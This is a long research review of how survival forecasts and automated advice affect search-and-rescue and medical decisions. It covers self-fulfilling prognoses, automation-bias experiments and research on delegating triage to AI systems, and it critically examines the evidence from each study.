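A German study supports the finding about clear signs. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients who were still comatose after three days and stayed on treatment for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. None of the 16 patients with two or more unfavourable signs in the second week had a good outcome. One of the 15 patients with two or more in the first week did, and that patient's signs had cleared by the second week. The group of 16 is small. Even if one in ten such patients recovered, a group that size would include no recoveries nearly one time in five. The study also excluded 39 patients whose treatment had ended early, although their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who had poor outcomes.

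For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths from a single-centre American registry. In 64 percent of cases, at least one reviewer thought the patient would have had a 1 percent or better chance of waking and leaving hospital, but all the reviewers for a case agreed on this in only 16 percent. A 1 percent chance is a low threshold, and the median estimate was below it. In 564 of the cases, the patient had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, not after treatment was withdrawn because of brain damage.

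The reviewers had also trained in hospitals where such patients usually die. Elmer and colleagues describe a cycle in which a doctor expects a patient to die, treatment ends, the patient dies, and the doctor becomes more confident in predicting the next death. A machine-learning model trained on records of these cases could spread the error, a risk that De-Arteaga and Elmer (2023) review in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*.

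### Measured in hospitals, inferred in rescue

In search and rescue, the loop is only inferred from evidence for parts of it. Coordinators use survival forecasts when they decide whether to suspend a search, and people have turned up alive after searches ended, but nobody has shown that a low forecast ended those searches. The long margins that American coordinators added in 2008 would also have weakened the loop.

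To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare similar cases in which crews searched for different lengths of time. Recording search times alone is not enough. *Missing incidents and the risk of harm in persons living with dementia* covers 1,041 cases from Swedish police records. Half were over within about 82 minutes, and the longest lasted 137 hours. Longer searches were associated with more harm to the missing person, but the searching didn't necessarily cause it. Easy cases end quickly, and a person who has fallen in a ditch is harder to find and more likely to be injured.

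### Searching past the limit

The most direct way to break the loop is to continue some searches that would otherwise stop because of the forecast. In the example of 1,000 missing people, the service could continue 200 of the searches, chosen at random, and would expect to rescue four people. Since it continued one search in five, multiplying by five gives the correct estimate of 20 rescues for the whole group.

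The choice of which searches to extend has to be random, because coordinators would otherwise tend to keep searching for people who seemed tough or whose families had called the newspapers, and the result would apply only to people like them. Several services would probably also have to pool their cases to get enough of them. If each extended search had a 2 percent chance of finding someone alive, 50 searches would find nobody alive 36 percent of the time, and a small service might wrongly conclude that its limit was safe. With 200 searches, the chance of finding nobody alive is below 2 percent.

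Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a different kind of trial for medicine, one that randomly selects which doctors can see a model's predictions. A rescue service could randomly select which districts see the forecasts, then compare how many people each group of districts brought back alive. This would test how the forecast affects decisions without requiring any coordinator to let a lottery decide a particular search.

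Emergency doctors have learned about survival limits by treating patients past them. European guidelines set a limit of 15 minutes of resuscitation before emergency chest surgery for cardiac arrest caused by injury, and earlier research had found no survivors beyond it. In *Characteristics and outcome of traumatic cardiac arrest*, a report from a Swedish trauma centre, four of 12 survivors of the surgery had exceeded the limit. So had 15 of 92 survivors in four other reports. These figures leave out the patients who died, so they show that some patients survive past 15 minutes but not how likely survival is.

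In Japan, ambulance crews are not allowed to stop resuscitating a patient before reaching hospital. *Neurological outcomes in children dead on hospital arrival* studied children whose collapse nobody had seen, whose hearts showed no electrical activity at first, and whose circulation did not return on the way. About 4 percent were alive a month later, well above the 1 percent survival rate that doctors have used as the threshold for futile treatment. If crews had been allowed to stop, some of these survivors might have died at the scene, and their deaths might have been counted as evidence that stopping was right.

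### Better records and clearer forecasts

A service can learn a good deal without extra searching. The American command centres that kept searching past the forecast were already gaining the experience they needed. To learn from it, they would have had to record the forecast the coordinator saw, the hours and area searched, the estimated probability of detection, and the reason for stopping. They would also have had to list people they never found as "fate unknown", and add the outcome for anyone who later turned up alive or whose time of death a pathologist could estimate.

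Detection estimates make it possible to count people whom nobody rescued. If the extended searches give each living person a one-in-three chance of rescue, then 20 rescues suggest that about 60 people were alive:

20 ÷ 1/3 = 60

If the service overestimates its chance of finding people, it will underestimate how many were alive.

Forecasts should also include what the service plans to do. "Two percent" could mean the chance of being alive now, the chance of rescue if two boats search until dusk, or the chance of rescue if the search stops now. A coordinator deciding whether to stop needs the last two. If they are 2 percent and 0.1 percent, continuing raises the chance of rescue by 1.9 percentage points. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this kind of forecast, known as prediction under intervention, but it requires either trial data or records of everything that influenced both the decision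 and the outcome.

Rescue has an advantage over medicine here because cold water cools a person at the same rate whether or not anyone is searching. A physical model can therefore estimate survival without relying on records of past searches, and the planner can combine that estimate with the chance of detection under each search plan. Someone still has to check the model against people found late, which requires some searches to continue past the model's survival limit.

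### The cost to crews

The obvious objection to such searches is that they cost money and endanger crews for people who are probably dead. *An agent-based model reveals lost person behavior* reports that searches for 46,609 people in U.S. national parks between 2004 and 2014 cost about $51.4 million, or $1,100 per person. At that price, continuing all 1,000 searches in the invented example would cost $1.1 million, or $55,000 for each of the 20 people saved. But long searches with aircraft cost far more than average. At fifty times the price, each life saved would cost $2.75 million.

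The danger to rescuers is a stronger objection to extended searches than the money. With the same team and the same risk as in the hill walker's case, 1,000 extended searches would save 20 people, and about 2.8 rescuers would die. If the chance of a rescue were 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, the searches would save only two people, fewer than the number of rescuers who would die, and the service should stop.

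But a service that always stops at its limit can't tell whether the chance of survival beyond it is 2 percent or 0.2 percent. That is a good reason to extend some searches as a trial, as long as conditions are safe and the crews aren't needed elsewhere. Drones could do part of the work where the terrain is dangerous. With these restrictions, the results would be less applicable to storms and avalanche slopes, where the case for stopping early is strongest anyway.

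## Do people follow automated advice when lives are at stake, and why?

People often follow wrong advice from a machine, even when asked to imagine that a mistake would kill someone. They can also ignore good advice, as when emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen missed some cardiac arrests while a correct alert was on their screens. None of the experiments described here involved a survival forecast or a search coordinator, so their relevance to rescue depends on how similar the tasks are.

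### Following a machine that gives bad advice

In the best-known experiment, now ten years old, a robot guided 26 people and performed badly for half of them (Robinette, Li and colleagues, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes how a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which led some volunteers into the wrong room and drove around in circles before taking them to a conference room. While they were inside with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to come in, and all 26 followed it.

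Following the robot may not have been over-reliance, because there was smoke in the hallway the participants had come through and the robot was pointing to an exit. The group was also small. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot they had just seen fail, a group of 13 would still include no refusals about one time in twenty.

The follow-up tests are more troubling, although only about 16 people took part. In one, an experimenter told some volunteers that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Most people still did not leave the way they had come in, though only some of them followed the robot's directions.

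*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to a robot's advice about killing. Alan Wagner, who worked on the fire experiment, helped design the study. Participants acted as drone operators and saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked as showing enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

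The robot warned participants that it could be wrong. It could not process images, and it disagreed with participants in half of the trials whether or not they were right, so its advice was no better than chance.

| | Students in a laboratory | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
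| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

Students who ignored the robot would have stayed at about 72 percent accuracy, while those who switched whenever its answer differed from theirs would have been right in only about 28 percent of those trials.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have been expected to notice that the robot was faulty, because it disagreed so often. But they had very little to go on, since nobody told them which answers were correct. Suppose the robot had been a good adviser that was right 80 percent of the time. If its mistakes were unrelated to those of a student who was right 72 percent of the time, the two would disagree in this share of trials:

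0.80 × 0.28 + 0.20 × 0.72 = 0.37

That is four or five trials out of 12, and the useless robot disagreed in six. Twelve trials are too few to tell the two robots apart reliably. The participants mistakenly assumed that an untested machine was competent. In the online experiment they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and those who rated the robot furthest above themselves changed their answers most readily.

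The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box, and in 68 percent of disagreements with a humanlike robot on the screen. This matters for rescue because a survival forecast is usually just a number on a screen.

People may be more guarded when the advice is about right and wrong. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, several participants wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and nobody who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But participants were reporting their own reasons, and advice can influence someone who believes the decision was their own. A survival forecast is also closer to the drone task than to these ethical decisions, because it concerns a factual question that seems suited to a machine.

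### Does training help?

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested software for recognising patients who are about to need emergency care. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each looked at ten cases and rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. Every case included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and some also included an algorithm's estimate of the chance of an emergency, notes on the relevant data, or both.

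Accurate predictions improved the participants' performance by 50 to 60 percent. The most inaccurate predictions worsened it by more than 100 percent, even when the notes on the same screen did not support them. The notes had little effect, and Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed them.

The researchers tested how people coped with good, mediocre and poor predictions, so the results don't reflect how often such an algorithm would be wrong on a hospital ward. As a rough guide, suppose that a very bad prediction does twice as much harm as a good one does good. The software would then help on average as long as fewer than a third of its predictions were that bad. But the harm would fall on the patients it misjudged, who might be the same kind of patient every time. Survival models also misjudge certain kinds of people. The Army's model, for example, would have counted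 the Channel swimmer as dead.

The 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) offers better evidence on training. It compared 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

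In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and members of the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages include rounds when the AI was right. For rounds when it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

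The cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing. The young members of the public made almost no distinction. Neither group responded very differently to the AI and the human analyst, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

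Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' better results, but the study can't confirm it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets also started out better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people were more likely to refuse good advice than to accept bad advice. The 45 percent figure is doubtful. The 702 members of the public completed 3,510 easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 1,560 of those rounds should have included it. The percentages are based on 1,592 rounds, which suggests that they include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, someone who gave the right answer, heard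 the AI agree and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

### Alerts that dispatchers ignored

The clearest evidence of under-reliance comes from real emergencies. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a machine-learning program on live calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service, where the dispatchers were nurses and paramedics, between September 2018 and December 2019. The program analyzed each call and, every second, updated its estimate of the chance of a cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, a random process determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the program did not explain its predictions.

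Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1 percent) when the alert appeared and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) when it was hidden. The difference could easily be due to chance. In both groups, dispatchers took an average of about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, although the program had usually identified it some 20 seconds earlier.

The alerts in this trial may still have helped. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95 percent confidence interval for their effect from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about seven. Dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5 percent of these arrests, so a gain of seven points would have prevented most of the misses.

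In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the cardiac arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen. The dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical, because 82 percent of the alerts in their group were false alarms. Yet acting on every alert across both groups would have identified 54 more arrests. It would also have required 1,519 more full emergency responses, about 28 for each extra arrest, and raised the total number of ambulances sent by 2.7 percent. This might have been worth it unless ambulances were scarce.

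Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given the dispatchers more training and the program needed to raise fewer false alarms. Speech recognition has improved since 2019, so the trial is better evidence of how dispatchers respond to an alarm that is usually false than of what a current program could detect.

### Starting from the model's number

A survival forecast is not a yes-or-no answer like the robot's. It gives a coordinator a number, which can influence their judgement even if they don't accept it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the tendency to give too much weight to the first figure one sees. One way to measure how far advice moves a person is:

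weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a coordinator thinks a missing sailor could live for 30 hours, the model predicts 10, and the coordinator settles on 20. The weight of advice is (20 − 30) ÷ (10 − 30), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the model, and a weight of 1 means adopting its prediction.

Moving halfway is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be better than either. It becomes a problem when people also move towards advice that is badly wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 28 people who work in pathology, more than half with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did it again two weeks later with predictions from a working machine-learning program. About half of the predictions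 were very accurate, and many of the others were far off.

On average, the program made participants' estimates more accurate. Without a time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the program's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own earlier estimate 0.55. Participants gave less weight to poor predictions, but still moved their estimates towards them.

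Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the program changed a practical conclusion. One kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the program (7 percent), a participant whose earlier estimate was on the correct side of this threshold moved to the wrong side, in agreement with a wrong prediction. In 29 cases, a correct prediction led the participant to correct a mistake. The program improved the average estimate, but it caused more harmful changes than helpful ones around this threshold, where treatment might depend on the estimate.

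Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the program, since people often give different answers when they judge the same image twice. To find out how many, the researchers would need a group that made both estimates without the program's help.

Even a coordinator who distrusts the forecast could anchor on it, as when American coordinators doubled a prediction they did not believe. A coordinator who sees the model's figure first also has no independent estimate to compare it with.

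### Checking, workload and time

People are more likely to accept advice that is hard to check. In the drone experiment, participants could not check the robot's answer because the mark had disappeared, and they usually gave in when it disagreed with them. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide, and they followed wrong advice much less often. The difference is large and fits this explanation, although the two rates are not directly comparable because some of the wrong advice about aircraft matched the participant's earlier answer.

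The inputs to a survival forecast are often easy to check. A coordinator can call a missing man's wife to ask which jacket he took, then rerun the program with the correct clothing. The forecast itself is much harder to check because nobody can measure his temperature until a team reaches him, so an error in the model may go unnoticed until the search is over.

A busy coordinator may not have time even for a phone call. Rosbach and colleagues note that most research links automation bias to multitasking. It also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the advice itself is hard to verify. A coordinator in the middle of a search may have to deal with tired crews, changing weather and a second emergency. Checking the man's jacket is easy to put off, especially since the program gives an equally precise number whether or not anyone checks.

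The effect of time pressure is less clear. The Georgia Tech researchers thought the robot might have become an authority figure in the urgency of the fire. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. But the staged fire differed from those simulations in other ways too, so urgency may not explain the difference in trust.

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by putting a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Participants relied on the program more when they were short of time, and an adjusted version of the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54. There were 19 harmful changes in each condition, but their average error was larger under the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. The researchers take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with so few cases and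 such widely varying errors, the difference could be due to chance.

Earlier studies of time pressure also had mixed results. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people relied more on automation when time was short, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that a time limit made it harder for people to move away from an AI's predictions of students' performance. Zong and Guo (2022) found no such effect on shoppers' price judgements.

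One possible explanation is that using advice also takes time. Accepting it is fastest when the answer is already on the screen, but ignoring it may be faster when a person has to open another program or interpret a graph. A ten-second countdown also does not represent a search well, because a coordinator may have hours to decide when to stop but only a few minutes to choose where the first team goes.

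### Changing a plan and defending the change

Once a team is following a plan based on a forecast, a coordinator may be reluctant to change it. None of these experiments tested this, and some of that reluctance is reasonable. In the invented case of the hill walker, suppose the team is on its way to the gully when his wife says that he always comes down through the forest. The coordinator raises the probability that he is in the forest from 30 to 45 percent and lowers the probability for the gully from 45 to 35 percent. The team could turn around and reach the forest at half past one, the same time it would have reached the gully. With the same detection probabilities as before and a survival forecast of 70 percent in both places, the scores are:

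Gully: 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.147

Forest: 0.45 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.158

The team should turn around, but only by a small margin. If turning back took long enough for the survival forecast to fall to 60 percent, the forest would score 0.135 and the team should keep going. The coordinator shows bias by never doing this calculation, or by dismissing what the wife says because the team has already left. The Dover coordinator made a similar mistake about the rescued boat in 2021, although no forecast was involved.

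A coordinator may also believe that overriding the model is harder to defend than following it. If a search ends at the predicted time of death, the coordinator can point to the forecast. If the search continues for another day and a crew member dies, someone will ask why the coordinator ignored it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for equally harmful action. Following a recommendation may feel more like inaction because it leaves the proposed plan unchanged.

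However, rescuers can also face pressure to keep searching past the predicted time of death. When the press and politicians are watching, as in some American searches, stopping at that point could be harder to defend than continuing. The direction of the pressure probably depends on who will question the decision.

The drone experiment provides a little evidence about this motive. Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to change their answers, which suggests that they believed it rather than simply deferring to it. But participants didn't have to justify their decisions to a superior or a family, so the experiment can't show how much having to do so would matter in a rescue service.

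### Why rare errors are harder to catch

An aid that is usually right gives people a good reason to follow it, and this makes its few errors harder to catch. Suppose a coordinator has to decide whether a missing person went up or down a valley, and is right 80 percent of the time in such cases. If an aid is also right 80 percent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the coordinator's, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the aid is right 98 percent of the time, the chance that it is the one that is wrong in a disagreement is:

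(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 0.016 ÷ 0.212 = 0.075

The coordinator should therefore side with the aid unless there is further evidence. Over 1,000 cases, always following the aid would lead to 20 mistakes, compared with 200 for the coordinator alone. But in 16 of those 20 cases, the coordinator would be giving up a correct answer. To find those 16, the coordinator would have to investigate all 212 disagreements, and 196 of those checks would only confirm that the aid was right. After enough of these, most people would probably stop checking.

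A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In Copenhagen, where most alerts were false, dispatchers made the opposite mistake and trusted the alerts too little. But seeing errors does not always make people careful. All 13 people who had just watched the Georgia Tech robot fail still followed it.

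Errors are also harder to notice in rescue. A nurse usually finds out within hours whether a patient had an emergency, but a coordinator who suspends a search may never find out whether the forecast was right. Coordinators could therefore come to trust a survival model as if it were right 98 percent of the time, although no test has shown accuracy close to that.

### How much of this applies to search coordinators?

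The staged fire is the least relevant of these experiments, because the volunteers were following a guide out of a building, while a coordinator compares several sources of information and can ask for more. The effect in the drone experiment would probably also differ in size for coordinators, most of whom know more about searching than a student knows about spotting enemies from the air. But that experiment is still relevant because, as in survival forecasting, people could not check the advice and nobody told them afterwards whether it had been right.

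Experience should reduce over-reliance but not eliminate it. In the pathology study, people with more than 15 years of experience relied on the program about 0.18 less, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those with under five years. The average was about 0.5, so even the most experienced people gave the program considerable weight. This study is probably the best guide to how a survival forecast affects a coordinator, because its participants were professionals who had to combine a program's number with their own estimate.

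The Copenhagen trial is closest to rescue in its setting, but following its alerts meant sending more help, whereas following a low survival forecast can mean ending a search. Acting on a mistaken alert usually led to an unnecessary ambulance trip, while acting on a mistaken forecast can lead to a death. People may resist that kind of forecast more strongly. In the drone experiment, participants who had first identified a target as civilian were less likely to change their minds than those who had identified it as an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less easily persuaded to cause harm than to refrain from it.

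If coordinators feel the same way, they will be slower to accept a forecast that supports ending a search than one that supports continuing it. The American coordinators' long margins are consistent with this, although distrust of the model could also explain them. Coordinators might scrutinize a forecast less when it only affects which area to search first, because sending a team to the gully doesn't feel like abandoning someone in the forest.

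## Should a system ever make the choice by itself?

A system can reasonably make a rescue choice by itself if people can discover its mistakes in time to correct them. This is often possible when the system chooses the order in which teams search several areas, but rarely when it chooses to end a search, because nobody is then looking for evidence of a mistake. Most research on giving such choices to AI systems concerns *triage*, the ranking of casualties for treatment, and the U.S. military has funded much of it.

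### The case for delegation

The oldest argument for letting a system decide is accuracy. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical rules usually predict at least as well as experienced clinicians, and later comparisons have mostly supported him. One reason is that a rule gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, and people often don't. But this advantage belongs to rules tested on many similar cases. Researchers have checked the Army's survival model against only a few experiments and accidents, so nobody knows whether it predicts better than an experienced coordinator.

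Machines also don't tire. The Dover coordinator who lost track of a sinking boat in 2021 had worked for 12 hours without a break. Fatigue would not have affected a program that kept every case open until someone confirmed the rescue. But a rested second officer could also have kept the cases open, so that night is just as good an argument for better staffing.

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* that there is an urgent need for systems that decide without human oversight when a choice has to be made within seconds. Their example of a difficult decision is the shooting at a Las Vegas concert in October 2017, after which one nearby hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds. If they had all arrived at once and one doctor had spent 30 seconds sorting each of them, the last would have waited more than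 an hour and a half.

A small team at the hospital made these decisions over several hours, so the case isn't evidence that they had to be made within seconds, but it shows how scarce a doctor's attention can become. When nobody is free to decide, the alternative to a program is treating people in the order they arrive, and a mediocre ranking could easily be better than that.

### The case against

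A prediction alone can't determine when a search should stop. In the invented case of the hill walker, the expected number of deaths among the fourteen volunteers is 0.0028. A service that counts every life equally would stop when the chance of finding him alive falls below 0.28 percent. One that gives its volunteers' lives twice as much weight would stop below 0.56 percent. At 0.4 percent, the first service would continue and the second would stop, although both accept the same forecast.

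The people who build triage software accept this point. DARPA (2025), the U.S. military's research agency, describes triage as a field in which experts often disagree, unlike tasks that have a clear right answer. Kitware, a software company that works for DARPA, argues in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* that real triage requires more than optimising a single measure such as the probability of survival. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, one physician said that parts of triage are not "necessarily quantifiable", and the physicians' median trust in the software they tried was 4 out of 10.

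The best reply is that people can choose the values in advance and leave the program to apply them. A service could set a limit of 0.28 percent after a calm public debate, and the limit would then stay the same even if a senator called. But this works only if the program measures what the service cares about. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* describes American software that was meant to direct extra care to the neediest patients but measured need by the cost of their care. The software gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients, even though race was not among its inputs. A search program trained on the length of past searches could similarly favor people from influential families if searches for such people had lasted longer.

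People may not be on guard against bias in these systems. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, participants described autonomous programs as free from bias more often than hospital staff. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) also saw advantages in speed and accuracy, but worried about substantial errors and a loss of dignity.

Another objection is that a program can't answer for a death. Mateescu (2026) points out that delegation was originally an idea about organisations, in which the person who hands over authority keeps supervising whoever receives it. A coordinator can question a deputy who called off a search, and the deputy has a reputation to lose. *Not someone, but something* (2025) similarly argues that delegation in medicine is a shared effort because doctor and patient both know they are vulnerable.

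The people who chose the program and set its limits can still answer for it, but only partly, and the law may not require them to. An official who approved a threshold three years ago can explain to a family why it seemed right in general, but not why it was right for this search, because the official never looked at it.

Unusual cases cause a more practical problem. The Army's survival model would have counted a living Channel swimmer as dead, and it can't accept the height of an eight-year-old. People misjudge unusual cases too, and a program can refuse to answer when an input is out of range, as the child's height would be. But it would still give a forecast for the swimmer if his height and weight and the water temperature were within the limits, because its inputs don't include whether someone is a Channel swimmer. A coordinator who learned this about the missing man would know to distrust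 the forecast.

### What triage asks of a system

Triage begins with facts that a machine might measure. *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue* (2020) describes START, a protocol in which first responders check a casualty's blood circulation, mobility, breathing and mental state. Military medics use categories such as "immediate", "delayed", "minimal" and "expectant". "Expectant" means the medics expect the person to die and will treat others first.

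A wrong label is more dangerous for an "expectant" patient, who is not expected to survive, than for a "delayed" one. A medic can move a delayed patient up if he gets worse, but an expectant patient may die because the label led medics to withhold lifesaving treatment, and his death would then seem to confirm the forecast.

Even perfect measurements don't determine who should be treated first. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a test in which a language model had to choose between an injured thief and a less injured person who had tried to stop him. Without special instructions, the model chose to treat the thief first because his injuries were worse. When the researchers gave it the same medical facts but told it to give weight to moral merit, it chose the other person.

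### How In the Moment matches an algorithm to a person

DARPA's In the Moment programme, which is still at the research stage, tries to build systems that make such choices as a particular trusted person would. When it announced the programme, DARPA (2022) planned to score how closely an algorithm matches a person and use the score to predict whether users would trust the algorithm. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as the willingness to delegate a difficult decision. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity and aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which nobody oversees the decision.

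The first step is to measure a person's decision-making attributes, their stable tendencies in weighing competing aims. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) ask participants to imagine being a combat medic. One question shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. People who favour the casualties most likely to survive score high on "volume of life", and people who go to the most critically injured score low.

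Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 questions per scenario. They used about 12 per attribute in one study and six in another, and turned each person's answers into a smooth curve that shows how often the person decides in a given way. They made a similar curve for the algorithm and compared the two using Jensen-Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q ÷ m)

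In a simplified case with two options, p is how often the medic chooses each option, q is how often the algorithm does, and m is the average of p and q. Suppose the medic chooses to save the greater number in 80 percent of cases. If the algorithm also does so in 80 percent, they match perfectly and the divergence is 0. If the algorithm does so in 60 percent, the divergence is 0.03, and if it does so in 20 percent, the divergence is 0.28. Two decision-makers who never choose the same option have a divergence of 1.

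Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, change how a language model decides by giving it a written description of an attribute. When the target is high fairness, they ask the model for five answers with instructions to be very fair and five with instructions to be unfair. Each answer given under the fair instructions adds one vote to the option chosen, and each given under the unfair instructions subtracts one. An option chosen in four of the fair answers and one of the unfair answers scores 3.

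They tested this on 62 written triage dilemmas. The best of their four models chose the answer that fitted the target about half the time without instructions, and 83 to 86 percent of the time with instructions and voting. Another model barely improved. These models date from 2023, so current ones would probably do better. But the researchers deliberately made it obvious which attribute each answer expressed, and choices about real casualties aren't that clear.

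In Kitware's later method, the language model only rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute. A simple calculation then picks the option whose rating is closest to the person's own score. This makes the choice easier to check, although the ratings can still be wrong.

### Do people delegate more readily to a matching algorithm?

In the first published results, from a trial run with 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between how closely an algorithm matched participants and how much they trusted it. After revising the scenarios, they found a link for volume of life in the next study, but no reliable link for "quality of life", the weight a person gives to how well patients will function after treatment. Both links appeared when they rescored the same study by a new method. Trying another method after a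 disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so they would need to repeat the test with new participants.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report firmer results from 64 military medical staff. Alignment across several attributes predicted trust with a correlation of 0.23, so it accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings. But when participants had to choose between a matched algorithm and an unmatched one, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. Kitware gives the same figure as the target for the second phase, up from 60 percent in the first.

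Participants were choosing between two algorithms, so the 85 percent figure shows which one they preferred, not whether they would have handed over the decision if they could have kept it. A medic who would never delegate triage to a machine could still prefer the algorithm whose approach matches his own.

Smith and colleagues tested 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the algorithm had made the same kind of choice as the participant. Removing explanations lowered trust by 0.45 on the statistical model's scale among people who disagreed with the algorithm, and by 0.11 among those who agreed. That difference could easily be due to chance, but if anything it points against Smith and colleagues' conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the algorithm.

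British military medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, describes the design but gives no results. The medics reviewed decisions attributed to a lead medic and learned only afterwards that an AI had made them. Cohn and colleagues also concealed whether a decision-maker was human. Concealing this isolates the effect of shared priorities, but someone who would delegate to an unnamed medic might refuse if they knew it was a program.

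These results are about trust and delegation, so they can't show whether patients would do better. An algorithm that copies a person's priorities can copy bad ones. McVay and colleagues measure, for example, the tendency to put casualties from one's own unit first, although the Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A medic with this bias may trust a matching algorithm because it has the same bias. Over-reliance would then be especially hard to notice, since the medic would see nothing to disagree with.

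### Can a drone tell who is alive?

Robots could collect the facts for triage before any medic arrives. DARPA runs a competition for such machines, the Triage Challenge. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for the competition, in which drones find the casualties and ground robots measure their vital signs. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes field tests with 20 simulated casualties. A robot team earned four points for correctly reporting severe bleeding or breathing trouble within a time limit, and two for a correct but late report. This tests whether robots can find injuries quickly in fog and dust, but not whether they should decide whom to treat.

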